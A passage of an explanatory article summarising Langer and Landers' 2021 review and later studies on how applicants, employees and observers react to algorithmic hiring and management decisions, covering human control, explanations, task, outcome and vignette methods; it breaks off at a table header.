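# Langer and Landers' 2021 Review of How Workers and Observers React to Algorithmic Decisions

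## What did Langer and Landers review, and what did they conclude?

Algorithmic decision-making means using a computer system to make decisions about people or to help a human make them. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, analyze recorded interviews, schedule shifts and set pay. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2021 survey of American, British and German executives. Over nine in ten executives whose companies had recruitment software said they used it to sort or sift applications, and 88% agreed that screening loses qualified people whose CVs don't exactly match the advertised job.

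*The future of artificial intelligence at work*, by the psychologists Markus Langer and Richard Landers, reviews how people react to algorithmic decisions. It appeared in October 2021 in volume 123 of the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*. Langer was then a postdoctoral researcher at Saarland University in Germany, according to the University of Freiburg's profile *Prof. Dr. Markus Langer*, and had spent the winter of 2019 to 2020 at the University of Minnesota, where Landers works. The review covers more than the workers mentioned in its title. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, describe it as covering decisions in management, healthcare and other settings. This account of the review is based on its abstract and on descriptions of it in later papers.

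### Who decides, who is judged and who watches

Early research on algorithmic decisions was mostly about the people who make them. Langer and colleagues describe experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants forecast how well students would perform and could use a statistical model's output as additional information. Dietvorst's group also found in 2015 that people stop using an algorithm once they see it make a mistake. Psychologists call the broader pattern algorithm aversion, a preference for a human decision over an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better.

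A forecaster in such an experiment can accept or reject the model's advice, but a job applicant has no such choice about an employer's software. Studying when people rely on an algorithm may therefore teach us little about how they feel when one judges them. Langer and Landers examined this neglected side. They call the person a decision is about, such as an applicant or employee, the second party, and someone who observes the decision without being its target a third party. The recruiter or manager who uses the system to decide about others is then the first party.

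Langer and Landers also distinguish automation, where the system makes the decision and no human has a say, from augmentation, where the system informs or recommends and a human keeps some control over the decision. Raisch and Krakowski (2021) used the same two terms in *Artificial Intelligence and Management* and treated the relation between them as a paradox.

The distinctions combine in a hypothetical case where an employer receives 400 applications for one post and a program scores every CV. The employer can use the scores in the hiring decision in several ways, and each looks different to the recruiter, the applicant and a bystander who already works at the firm.

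| Arrangement | Recruiter (first party) | Applicant (second party) | Employee looking on (third party) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program rejects every CV below a cut-off | Never sees the rejected CVs | Receives a refusal that no person considered | Hears that software turns people away |
| The program passes the top 20 CVs to the recruiter | Chooses among 20 people | Reaches a human only with a high enough score | Sees a colleague choose from a list that software drew up |
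| The program puts a score beside each CV | Reads all 400 and may overrule any score | Gets a human decision that the score may have swayed | Sees a colleague decide with software at hand |

A program that rejects applicants below a cut-off automates the decision, while one that puts a score beside each CV augments a human's decision. The shortlist does both, because a human decides about the applicant who ranks 12th, but the program has already rejected the one who ranks 50th. Applicants may not know which arrangement the employer uses, and they react to what they believe about it or what the employer has told them.

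### What counts as a reaction

Langer and Landers sort reactions into attitudes, perceptions and behavior. Their example of an attitude is how trustworthy people judge a system to be. Organizational research has distinguished trustworthiness from trust since a 1995 model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) summarizes. In that model, trustworthiness is the ability, benevolence and integrity that one party sees in another, while trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to what the other party does. Trust depends partly on perceived trustworthiness and partly on how readily a person trusts in general, and a later meta-analysis found that each has its own effect. An applicant may think a screening program is competent and still not want her application to depend on it. A questionnaire that asks only whether the program seems competent measures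 one part of trustworthiness, not trust.

Their example of a perception is fairness, which psychologists divide into several kinds. Binns and colleagues (2018) describe these kinds for algorithmic decisions in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. Procedural justice is how fair people find the way a decision was reached, rather than its result. Interactional justice is how respectfully people feel treated and how well someone explained the decision to them, though some researchers count the explanation separately, as informational justice. An applicant who accepts that a program applied sensible criteria evenly to everyone, but feels slighted by an unsigned two-line refusal, would rate procedural justice high and interactional justice low. The two can also affect each other. Binns and colleagues suggest that an explanation lets people assess whether a system's logic is just, and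 that this assessment may affect how fair they find the result.

*Algorithms in personnel selection* (2023), which cites Langer and Landers as a recent review, describes research on employees' reactions as mostly concerned with justice or fairness. It reports that the most prominent finding is that algorithms lower people's sense of justice, but that other studies found positive effects compared with human decisions.

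Behavior is what people do in response, and the review's example is reverse engineering automated decision processes, which means working out from the outside how a system decides. Job seekers do this when they guess what a screening program rewards. In interviews for *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), applicants described running job advertisements through word-cloud generators to find the key terms, then writing those terms into their CVs and cover letters. One participant did so because she was fairly sure that employers used AI.

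Workers at Shipt, a delivery company, responded more systematically after the company replaced its pay formula with an undisclosed one. *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* reports that the labor organization Coworker.org and Dan Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT, used a text-message chatbot to collect 6,503 pay records from 213 workers. They compared what each worker earned with what the old formula would have paid, and found that the new formula paid 41% of these workers less. Unlike the blind and low-vision applicants, who had only a hunch, the Shipt workers could test theirs against data. A researcher who collects only fairness ratings would miss both cases.

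### What can change a reaction

A moderator is a circumstance that makes an effect stronger, weaker or reversed. If people rate an algorithm as less fair than a manager for hiring decisions but equally fair for shift schedules, the task moderates the algorithm's effect on fairness ratings. Langer and Landers sort the moderators into five groups: the decision-making process, the system, the second or third party, the task, and the outputs and outcomes. There are examples of each in other studies.

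Who makes the final decision and whether an applicant can appeal are features of the process, while the error rate and whether an explanation is provided are features of the system. The two kinds of features often vary together in practice, since an employer who adds a human reviewer may also start to give reasons, so a study must be designed to separate their effects. One such design is the conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary independently, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choices. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between pairs of hiring systems. The systems differed in who decides, how often they err, and whether they offer an explanation, an opt-out, an appeal and an independent bias audit.

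Characteristics of the party are what people bring with them, such as a disability that makes them expect a screening program to count against them. The standard example for the task is a study by Min Kyung Lee that Langer and colleagues describe. People in the study thought an algorithm was less fair than a human manager at hiring and evaluating work, but saw little difference at assigning or scheduling it. The last group includes both the system's output, such as a score or a ranking, and the outcome for the person, such as an offer or a rejection. Experiments in *For Me or Against Me?* showed that whether a decision favors someone affects how fair that person finds an AI compared with a human decision-maker.

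The five groups show where to look for moderators, but neither the groups nor the moderators are listed in order of importance.

### The three conclusions

Langer and Landers conclude that reactions to automated decisions differ across augmentation contexts, where a human keeps some control over the decision. They also conclude that system design choices, such as transparency, are important but under-researched, and that the findings might not generalize well because the field relies too heavily on specific methods such as vignette studies.

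In their conclusion about human control, Langer and Landers do not specify the direction of its effect. A reader could easily infer that applicants prefer a recruiter who consults a program to a program that decides alone, but they do not claim this. They also leave open whether a little human control has as much effect as a lot. The two claims in their conclusion about design are in tension, because if few researchers have studied transparency, there must also be little evidence that it is important. That conclusion is best read as a judgment about what researchers should study. None of the three conclusions concerns the party, the task or the outcome, although these are three of the five groups of moderators.

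The conclusion about methods concerns vignette experiments, in which people read a short invented scenario, which the researcher varies at random, and say how they would react. In Lee's vignette study, participants read about a work assignment, a work schedule, a hiring decision or a work evaluation that came from either an algorithm or a human manager, then rated how fair it was and how far they trusted it. Random variation is the method's strength, because any reliable difference in the ratings must come from the difference in the text. The worry is that the participants' own jobs are not at stake.

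Langer and colleagues note that in many of the reviewed studies, researchers mainly varied the word for the system, and participants learned that a system was involved only through this word. In one study, researchers told participants that a "computer, using an automated algorithm" decided about travel expenses. In another, by Langer, people who recorded answers to interview questions learned only that a computer would analyze the recordings and evaluate their answers. The terms differed widely between studies, and the review collected them. Langer's group later compared ten terms, from "algorithm" to "robot", eight of which came from the review's overview.

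These sparse descriptions link the conclusions about methods and design. Participants who know only a system's name cannot react to how transparent it is, how it arrives at a score or how often it errs, so they have to fill in those details from whatever the word "algorithm" or "computer" brings to mind. If researchers run most of their experiments this way, they will learn a good deal about people's general ideas of algorithms but much less about which system an employer should buy or build.

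### What a review of this kind can establish

The abstract contains no pooled estimate of how strongly people react, and its conclusions are those of a narrative review, which describes and interprets research in words. Methodologists disagree about how much weight such reviews deserve. *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article* defines them rather dismissively as subjective overviews by an expert who selects the literature without criteria fixed in advance. *Systematic vs. Narrative Reviews in Sport and Exercise Psychology* defends them on the grounds that a narrative review may well use a systematic search, and that its purpose is to interpret and criticize a literature and to develop theory.

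A meta-analysis, by contrast, converts the studies' results into effect sizes on a common scale and averages them, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. *Interpretive analysis of 85 systematic reviews* (Melendez-Torres, O'Mara-Eves and colleagues, 2016) compared the reasoning in the two kinds of synthesis, using reviews of workplace health programs. Reviewers used narrative synthesis to work out what was going on and what overall picture emerged, and meta-analysis to find out whether a program worked and how well.

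Suppose three small experiments find no statistically significant gap between how fair people consider an algorithm and a manager, while one large experiment finds that people consider the algorithm less fair. A reader who counts studies may conclude that there is no effect. Yet all four may have measured a gap of about the same size, which only the large experiment could distinguish from chance. Averaging the effect sizes would reveal that gap. With enough studies, a meta-analyst can also test whether the gap is smaller when a human keeps control, and estimate by how much.

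Langer and Landers conclude that researchers have neglected design choices and rely too heavily on a few methods. A careful narrative review can support these two conclusions because they depend on what researchers have and have not studied. The conclusion about human control is about an effect, and estimating its direction and size required pooling the studies, as Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026) did in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*. But pooling does not solve the problem of method, because if most of the experiments in a meta-analysis use vignettes, its average is a more precise estimate of how people react to vignettes.

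## Do people react better when a human keeps control or the system is explained?

On average, people react somewhat worse to an algorithm than to a human decision-maker. Moritz and colleagues combined 365 effect sizes from 73 samples in 53 studies of human resource decisions, covering 24,578 people. Each effect size is a correlation between who decides and how people react, and a negative one means that people react worse to the algorithm. Moritz's coauthor Larissa Pomrehn gives the detailed results in the first essay of her 2025 dissertation. The correlation is −.13 both overall and for fairness, but it is most negative for trust (−.20) and for interactional justice, or how respectfully people feel treated (−.21). In an earlier review of 21 studies with 7,818 people, *A Meta-Analysis and Review About the (Un)Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Moritz also found that people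 saw algorithmic decisions as less fair and more threatening and were less attracted to organizations that used them.

A correlation of −.13 is small. If half the participants judge an algorithm and half judge a human, the gap d between the two groups' average ratings, in standard deviations, follows from the correlation r:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = −.26 / √(1 − .0169) ≈ −0.26

The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically fall from their average, so the gap is about a quarter of that distance. If the ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the human group will give a better rating than a randomly chosen person from the algorithm group about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the decision-maker made no difference.

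The results also vary widely around the average. In Pomrehn's essay, the true effects have an estimated standard deviation of .19 within studies and .13 between studies, or √(.19² + .13²) ≈ .23 combined. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie between −.58 and +.32, and roughly 29% are above zero, meaning that people react better to the algorithm. About two thirds of the variance lies within studies, which contributed seven effect sizes each on average, so the results depend heavily on which reaction researchers ask about or which version of a scenario people read.

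### Human control

*The future of artificial intelligence at work* left open whether human control improves reactions. In the meta-analysis, the correlation is −.16 for automation and −.04 for augmentation. The gap between reactions to algorithms and reactions to humans is therefore about a third of a standard deviation for automation and less than a tenth for augmentation.

Opinions of the employer are an exception, as they are no better under augmentation (−.16) than under automation (−.13). An applicant may accept that a recruiter who used a scoring program decided fairly and still think less of the company for using it.

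The statistical test behind the contrast between automation and augmentation has two degrees of freedom. A test that compares two groups has only one, so this test must have included a third category of studies. It can show that the three categories differ somewhere, but not that automation differs from augmentation. The augmentation studies may also have described different decisions from the automation studies, or asked about different reactions. An experiment that randomly assigns the level of human control avoids this problem.

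In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Chuyao Wang, Patrick Sturgis and Daniel de Kadt ran a conjoint experiment with 1,919 job seekers, three quarters of whom said that an AI had evaluated them before. Participants chose between hiring systems in which the AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human decided among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The AI wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The opt-out offered a human evaluation from the start, and the appeal offered a human review after a rejection.

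| Feature | Effect on the chance of being chosen (percentage points) | Change in that effect as wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 30% (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | +27.2 | −4.6 (−6.7 to −2.5) |
| Appeal | +15.6 | +0.1 (−2.0 to +2.2) |
| Opt-out | +12.9 | +0.5 (−1.6 to +2.6) |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 (−1.1 to +3.0) |
| Bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 (−0.9 to +3.2) |

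Human involvement had the largest effect of these features, at 27.2 points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% added 28.5 points, which is not reliably different. The authors caution that such comparisons don't show how much of one feature applicants would give up for another. The preference for human involvement was also widespread. Among participants who saw systems with and without a human, 77% chose those with a human at a higher rate, although this is a rough count because each person made only eight choices.

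These job seekers reacted nearly as well to a little human control as to a lot. Compared with an AI that decided alone, a human who decided after receiving the AI's suggestions added 28.7 points, and a human who decided only among applicants who had passed the AI's screening added 25.7. The gain with screening was about nine tenths as large, even though applicants rejected by the AI never reach a human. The three-point difference did not grow as the AI made more mistakes, although only a human who sees every application can notice whom the AI would wrongly reject. The presence of a human can also matter in law, since the right in Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation depends on whether a decision is solely automated.

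The human's role may matter too. Wang and colleagues contrast their result with a 2023 lending experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, in which adding a human supervisor did not change how fair people found the decision. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because the human in their own study makes the decision rather than supervising it. If that is right, an employer that only appoints someone to supervise the software probably won't get the full benefit of human involvement.

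### Why applicants want a human or an appeal

Applicants may want these features because the features correct mistakes, or because they show that the employer takes applicants seriously. The experiment tested the first explanation by varying the error rate. When a system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, three times as many of them need an appeal as when it rejects 10%. If people value an appeal only for the mistakes it reverses, they should value it more when the system makes more mistakes.

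People did not react better when a human kept control or the system was explained. A non-significant result would not have been enough to show this, because an imprecise study can miss a real change. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether any change is small enough to ignore. In a plan posted before they examined the data, they set the limit at five percentage points in either direction. The 90% confidence interval, the range of changes reasonably compatible with the data, lay entirely within that limit for the appeal, the opt-out, the explanation and the audit. For the appeal and the opt-out, it also lay within three points.

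Human involvement failed the test, but its value did not increase with the error rate. It added 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The decline was not significant in an alternative statistical model, so the authors do not conclude that people want a human less when the AI makes more errors.

An appeal also kept its value when a human was already involved. It gained 2.5 points in the main analysis, though again not reliably in the alternative model, while the opt-out was worth the same with or without a human involved. Job seekers apparently did not see the right to a human review and a human decision as substitutes.

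All this fits the idea that people value a procedure partly for what it shows about their standing. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 finding by Lind, Kanfer and Earley that people judge a decision fairer when they have a chance to speak, even if it comes too late to change the result. But the hiring experiment cannot rule out two other explanations. Applicants may doubt that appeals work at a company whose system makes so many mistakes, or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. Either belief could keep applicants from valuing an appeal more as the error rate rises, even if they cared only about correcting errors.

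Choosing a system also does not mean accepting it, because participants could not refuse both. When the researchers asked separately whether an employer has the right to use AI in this way, the average answer was 2.85 on a five-point scale, while the average intention to apply to such an employer was 3.24. About 150 people, or 7.8% of the sample, doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but intended to apply anyway. The researchers do not conclude from this that applicants apply despite disapproving, because each measure was a single question, but they warn employers that the number of applications is an imperfect sign of acceptance.

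They also acknowledge that the choices were hypothetical, that participants from the online panel Prolific do not represent all job seekers, and that the study included no observers. All the features were free and of unspecified quality, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. The 15.6 points for an appeal are therefore best read as how much applicants valued the promise of one, which they had no reason to test.

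### Explaining a decision and describing a system

The conclusion that transparency is important but under-researched is harder to test, because researchers use "transparency" for different kinds of information. An employer can tell an applicant why it rejected her or what data its system uses and how, and the evidence for giving reasons is better than the evidence for describing the system.

Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected by an AI?*, asked 921 working-age Austrians to imagine applying for a senior marketing manager job. In the scenario, the interview questions felt too personal and the application was rejected. Participants learned that either an AI chatbot or a human recruiter had conducted the interview and selected the candidates. Half of the rejection letters gave no reason. The others explained that the top candidates had at least 15 years of experience in the field,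 along with senior management and industry experience. Participants then rated the outcome, the process, their treatment and their willingness to recommend the company from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | AI, no explanation | AI with explanation | Human, no explanation | Human with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Fairness of the process | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
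| Interpersonal treatment | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.06 | 2.26 |
| Willingness to recommend | 1.49 | 1.86 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

The explanation raised the ratings of the AI by 0.32 to 0.52 points and those of the human by at most 0.20, but the experience was still a bad one, with every average below the midpoint of 3. Without an explanation, the human scored 0.32 points higher than the AI on the outcome and 0.37 higher on interpersonal treatment. With an explanation, the gap was 0.05 on both. The extra benefit for the AI was statistically significant for these two ratings but not for the other two.

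An explanation only halved the human's lead on the fairness of the process, from 0.42 to 0.22. This may be because the letter compared the applicant with stronger candidates, which helps to justify the result, but contained nothing about how the chatbot had assessed her answers.

Information about how a decision-maker works had no such benefit in Pomrehn and Wehner's *Employee Affective Reactions to Algorithmic Management*. They asked 354 German employees to read about a manager or an algorithm that allocated work, allocated training or evaluated performance. Some participants read a fuller description of what the decision drew on, such as speech rate, voice intensity and eye and body movements. The researchers expected the fuller description to worsen reactions when an algorithm decided, based on the idea of a "transparency paradox", that people welcome information up to a point and react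 badly to more.

The fuller description lowered people's sense that they could show their abilities by 0.47 points on a five-point scale when a human manager decided, but by only 0.08 when an algorithm did. It had no reliable effect on how creepy people found the situation. Pomrehn and Wehner suggest that two reactions to the algorithm may cancel out, because people like knowing how it works but dislike learning how much it records about them.

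The third essay in Pomrehn's dissertation analyzes the same 354 people and finds that information about the algorithm worsened reactions to training allocation and performance evaluation. The earlier analysis could have missed this because it averaged the effect of transparency over all three tasks. But only about 30 people read each of the 12 versions of the scenario, so an effect for a single task rests on very few answers. That is too little evidence to justify withholding information from employees, but it is a reason to run a larger study.

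At face value, these studies suggest that explaining a decision helps and describing a system does not. The difference makes psychological sense, because a rejected applicant can learn from a reason what the successful candidates had that she lacked, but from a description she may learn only what the system recorded. However, the information also differed in how relevant it was to the job. Most people would accept experience as a criterion for a senior post, but an employee may well doubt that her eye movements are relevant to her performance.

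The results for human managers suggest that the relevance of the data matters. The fuller description made people react worse to a human as well, so learning how an algorithm works cannot be the only problem. A rejection letter that cited an applicant's eye movements might do just as badly, and a description of a system that counts years of experience might do well. To test this, researchers would have to vary separately whether people receive a reason or a description and whether it refers to relevant or intrusive data. They would also have to measure the same reactions in every case. The Austrian study mainly measured fairness, while the German one mainly measured creepiness, privacy and the chance to show one's abilities.

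The conjoint experiment does not answer the question either. An explanation added 12.8 points to a system's chance of being chosen, about as much as the opt-out. But participants never saw an explanation. They read only that it would be "meaningful", under the heading "Transparency". Some may have imagined being told why they were rejected, and others being told how the system scores people. An employer cannot infer from their choices that applicants would welcome a list of the data its software collects.

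## Does it matter who is judged, for what, and with what result?

The other moderators in Langer and Landers' framework are the party being judged, the task and the outcome. An employer can add a recruiter or an explanation to its hiring process, but it cannot choose applicants' past experiences, and it has to reject most applicants whatever software it buys.

### Targets and observers

People affected by a decision and people observing it react only slightly differently in the meta-analysis by Moritz and colleagues. Later papers cite the review for the claim that the two groups differ, which is plausible because a rejected applicant wants to know whether she deserved it, while an observer can ask more coolly whether the company hires well. According to the detailed results of the meta-analysis in Pomrehn's dissertation, the correlation is −.14 for people personally affected by the decision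 and −.10 for people not affected, so the gaps between algorithm and human are 0.28 and 0.20 standard deviations. The two correlations do not differ significantly, and neither do those for applicants, employees and human resources (HR) professionals.

This is not a clean test of the claim, because the unaffected group can include users of the system as well as observers. Suppose half of the group's results came from observers, with an average correlation of −.18, and half from recruiters who use the system, with an average of −.02. The group's average would be −.10, as in the meta-analysis, even though observers reacted worse than targets and recruiters hardly minded. If the two figures were swapped, the average would be the same but the conclusion about observers would be the opposite.

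Sorting people by occupation does not reliably separate those affected by a decision from those who observe it. HR professionals usually use such systems, but an employee may be the target of a decision or a colleague who hears about it. Studies of affected people may also describe different decisions than other studies do. A better experiment would describe the same decision to all participants and randomly assign whether it affects them or someone else.

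The second essay in Pomrehn's dissertation, on psychological distance, gives some support to the claim. Psychological distance is how remote something feels, for instance because it lies in the future or happens to another person. In experiments with 405 and 317 people, greater distance led to more favorable views of algorithms. If the same holds for bystanders, a company that asks its current staff about its hiring software will get more favorable answers than its applicants would give. But distance doesn't depend only on whether someone is the target of a decision or an observer. An employee may feel distant from her own evaluation if it is a year away, and she may feel very close to a colleague's evaluation if she will face the same system next week.

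Pomrehn also found that positive and negative beliefs about algorithms coexisted. This can happen because the same trait may count both for and against an algorithm. As *For Me or Against Me?* points out, software that cannot take personal circumstances into account may seem rigid and impersonal, but it may also seem consistent and free of personal bias. If an applicant believes both, a single fairness rating shows only how the two beliefs balance out. A middling score could come from strong feelings in both directions or from indifference.

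### The task

The best-known evidence that the task matters comes from Lee's (2018) *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*. Lee distinguished tasks that call for "mechanical" skills, such as processing numbers, from tasks that call for "human" skills, such as making subjective judgments and understanding emotions. Lee classed assigning and scheduling work as mechanical tasks, and hiring people and evaluating work as human ones. Lee recruited the 228 participants, all Americans, through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk in September 2016.

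Participants considered the algorithm less fair and less trustworthy than a human manager at the human tasks, hiring and evaluation, and its decisions evoked more negative emotion. They said that the algorithm lacked intuition and subjective judgment, and that it is dehumanizing to have a machine evaluate a person. Lee had expected people to find the algorithm fairer at these tasks, because they leave the most room for a manager's bias.

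People rated the algorithm and the manager similarly on the mechanical tasks, but for different reasons. They attributed the manager's fairness to authority and the algorithm's to efficiency and objectivity. Some were also pleased by a manager's decision because it might bring recognition, while they saw the algorithm as both a helpful tool and a possible way to track workers. An employer that switches to scheduling by software might therefore see no change in fairness ratings, even though some staff miss the recognition that a manager's decision could bring.

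The finding of similar ratings is also weaker than it looks. With four tasks and two kinds of decision-maker, 228 people make about 28 for each combination. For two groups of that size, the smallest gap that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level is, in standard deviations, about

2.8 × √(2 / 28) ≈ 0.75

That is nearly three times the average gap in the meta-analysis. People could well have moderately disliked scheduling by algorithm, and Lee's comparison for that task would have missed it. The algorithm's disadvantage in hiring and evaluation is better established, since it was large enough to be detected even in a small study.

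Lee's participants also judged whether a decision was fair to a character in the scenario, so they answered as observers. The study therefore shows which tasks observers think an algorithm should leave to people. An employee who has to find childcare to fit the shifts that software gives her may react more negatively to algorithmic scheduling than they did. Calculating pay is a highly mechanical task, yet the Shipt workers distrusted their new pay formula enough to collect thousands of records to check it.

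Moritz and colleagues found no significant difference in reactions between interviews, screening and career development. This is consistent with Lee's distinction, because all three tasks involve judging people's abilities or potential and so belong with hiring and evaluation on the human side. The researchers caution that the tasks may be too alike to produce different reactions. To test Lee's distinction, they would need to compare such tasks with scheduling or assigning work, preferably in studies where the participants get the shifts themselves.

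### The outcome

Jungmin Choi and Melody Chao found in *For Me or Against Me?* that people's reaction to an AI settling a dispute between colleagues depends on whether they win. Settling such a dispute seems to require human skills in Lee's sense, so we would expect people to object to the AI whatever the result. The paper reports six experiments with 2,794 people in total. In the first, students at an Asian university imagined that they were interns in a dispute with another intern over who deserved the credit for a project and an offer to return to the company. Either an HR manager with ten years of experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. The students rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, American adults imagined a similar dispute with a coworker over a bonus.

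| Experiment | AI's rating minus manager's after a win | AI's rating minus manager's after a loss | Manager's rating, loss minus win | AI's rating, loss minus win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return offer (177 students) | −0.23 (not significant) | +0.72 | −1.84 | −0.89 |
| Bonus (421 Americans) | −0.31 (not significant) | +0.53 | −2.35 | −1.51 |

Losers considered the AI fairer than the manager, while winners' ratings of the two did not reliably differ. The result still mattered more than who decided. Losers rated even the AI much lower than winners rated either decision-maker.

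Choi and Chao argue that people who get what they want have little reason to ask how the decision was made, while people who lose look for signs of prejudice and find fewer in a machine they believe has no emotions. The fourth experiment supports the part about emotions. In it, 218 students took a test of how fast they could click on dots, and supposedly either an AI or a research assistant assessed their practice round. All of them then learned they had to do five more rounds. Those with the AI considered their assessor fairer, and statistical analysis linked this to how unemotional the assessor seemed, but not to how objective it seemed.

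Students who rated their assessor as fairer also did better in the final round, which Choi and Chao interpret as a sign that feeling fairly assessed made them try harder. But the students gave these ratings after that round, so a good final score may instead have led them to rate the assessor as fairer.

The AI did not always have an advantage when the result was bad. In the third scenario, which the researchers ran with 248 Americans and then with 638 people from other countries, participants imagined that they worked for a transportation company and had caused an accident by speeding. The decision-maker let them off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them. The AI had an advantage in fairness only when it dismissed them, even though a three-month suspension is also a bad result. Perhaps people who have caused an accident expect a penalty and regard a suspension as lenient. If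 so, reactions depend on how the result compares with what people expected, and an applicant who never expected to get the job may react differently from one who was sure of it.

The wording of the questions may also have raised the AI's scores. Two of the three ratings concerned bias and impartiality, on which people tend to judge machines favorably. None concerned whether the decision-maker had understood the person's situation, which is where Lee's participants faulted the algorithm.

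In the last experiment, all 1,092 participants lost the bonus, and some of those with the AI also read that an algorithm trained on managers' decisions can copy their biases. Choi and Chao conclude that this warning removes the AI's advantage, but their figures suggest a weaker effect. The coding they describe compares each group with the average of all three. The AI was 0.14 points above that average without the warning and 0.01 above it with the warning, so the manager must have been 0.15 below it. The AI therefore led the manager by about 0.29 points without the warning and 0.16 with it. The warning may have roughly halved the lead, but the published coefficients do not directly test whether that drop was more than chance.

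Studies of hiring don't clearly follow this pattern. In the Austrian experiment on rejected applicants, people who received no reason rated the AI as less fair than the human recruiter, the reverse of what Choi and Chao found for losers. *For Me or Against Me?* also cites earlier research in which applicants reacted better to a human than to an algorithm when they were accepted, but not when they were rejected. Choi and Chao suggest that applicants care who decided when they get the job they hoped for, while employees care when they lose something they already had and feared losing.

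They did not test this account, and the Austrian result does not fit it well, because those applicants had a job to gain and still reacted worse to the AI when it rejected them. What people knew about the decision may explain more. In most of Choi and Chao's workplace scenarios, participants read that the decision-maker had looked at similar past cases, their own record and company policy. The Austrian applicants without an explanation had no such information about the chatbot, and giving a reason for the rejection closed much of the gap. Perhaps people accept bad news from an AI if they have reason to think it based the decision on the right things. An experiment could test this by varying both the result and the information, for applicants and employees.

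A rejection can also hurt in ways that fairness ratings don't measure. Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen* (2026) presents a study of people whose online job application was turned down by a human or an algorithm. The two groups' immediate emotions did not differ significantly, but those rejected by a human scored about half a standard deviation higher on both rumination and self-blame. This seems at odds with the idea that people find an AI's rejection better justified, since people who think they were judged fairly have more reason to blame themselves. Some applicants may find an algorithm's rejection easier to bear because they don't take its assessment of them seriously.

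### Experience of discrimination

If people who get a bad result favor an AI because they suspect humans of prejudice, then people who have met with prejudice should be more open to it. Koch‐Bayram, Kaibel and colleagues (2023), in *Click to begin your digital interview*, found that applicants who had experienced discrimination viewed algorithmic decisions more positively than applicants who had not. The finding compares applicants with each other, so it does not show that either group preferred an algorithm to a human. Researchers also cannot assign a history of discrimination at random, so the two groups may differ in age, occupation or other ways that affect how they see software.

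Opinion surveys suggest the hope is widespread. *For Me or Against Me?* cites a 2022 Pew Research Center survey in which 54% of respondents who saw racial and ethnic discrimination as a problem in hiring and performance evaluation thought AI would make these practices fairer, while 13% thought it would make the problem worse. These are mostly the views of observers, though, and people may judge AI in general more favorably than a program that has just rejected them.

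The hope also depends on how people think the software learns. In an earlier study that Choi and Chao describe, people who expected discrimination preferred an algorithm to a human evaluator because they assumed it was more accurate and had no emotions. The preference disappeared once they learned that such algorithms train on past human judgments. An employer that advertises its software as free of prejudice may therefore appeal most to applicants who expect discrimination, who would also have the most reason to feel betrayed if the claim were false. In early 2023 a job candidate sued a cloud software company, claiming that its AI-based hiring software discriminated against Black and older applicants.

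## Do answers to invented scenarios predict how people react at work?

Most participants in the experiments described so far only imagined the decision they were judging. Langer and Landers' third conclusion is that findings from such vignette studies might not generalize well.

Vignettes are good at isolating a single cause because two versions can be identical except that one says "manager" and the other says "algorithm". When an employer replaces its interviewers with software, much else changes too. Applicants may get an earlier appointment, different questions or a technical fault, and any of these could affect the ratings they give.

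People who read an invented scenario have nothing at stake and never see the system work or fail. They also answer only once, whereas an employee may deal with the same scheduling software every week.

### What the name of a system changes

Many of the studies that Langer and Landers reviewed told participants little about the system beyond its name, so Langer and colleagues tested how much the name matters in two online experiments, mostly with British participants. In the first, 397 people rated a system knowing only its name, which was one of ten terms such as "computer", "robot" or "decision support system". The name alone accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar people found the system, 36% in how clearly they could picture it and 18% in how capable they thought it was. Average capability ratings on a five-point scale were 4.23 for "computer", 4.01 for "artificial intelligence"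 and 3.44 for "sophisticated statistical model", although all three terms could describe the same software.

However, the name made no significant difference when the same people compared the system with humans at 13 tasks. On a scale where 3 means "as good as a human", the estimated rating for "artificial intelligence" was 3.7 for making work schedules, 2.7 for evaluating application documents and 2.1 for evaluating job interviews. The researchers suggest that an explicit comparison with humans may lead people to treat every name as just "not a human". If so, the name should matter most in studies that ask about a system on its own.

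In the second experiment, 622 people read one of two scenarios from Lee's study. In one, the decision-maker uses data on past breakdowns to tell Chris, a factory worker, which machine component to check. In the other, the decision-maker evaluates Chris's performance in a customer service center from the content and tone of his calls. The decision-maker was either a manager or a system with one of six names. Participants answered one question about fairness and one about trust, each on a scale from 1 to 7. They also answered seven questions about aspects of procedural justice such as bias, accuracy and the chance to appeal, on a scale from 1 to 5.

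| Decision-maker | Evaluating work: fairness | Evaluating work: trust | Evaluating work: procedural justice | Assigning work: fairness | Assigning work: trust | Assigning work: procedural justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
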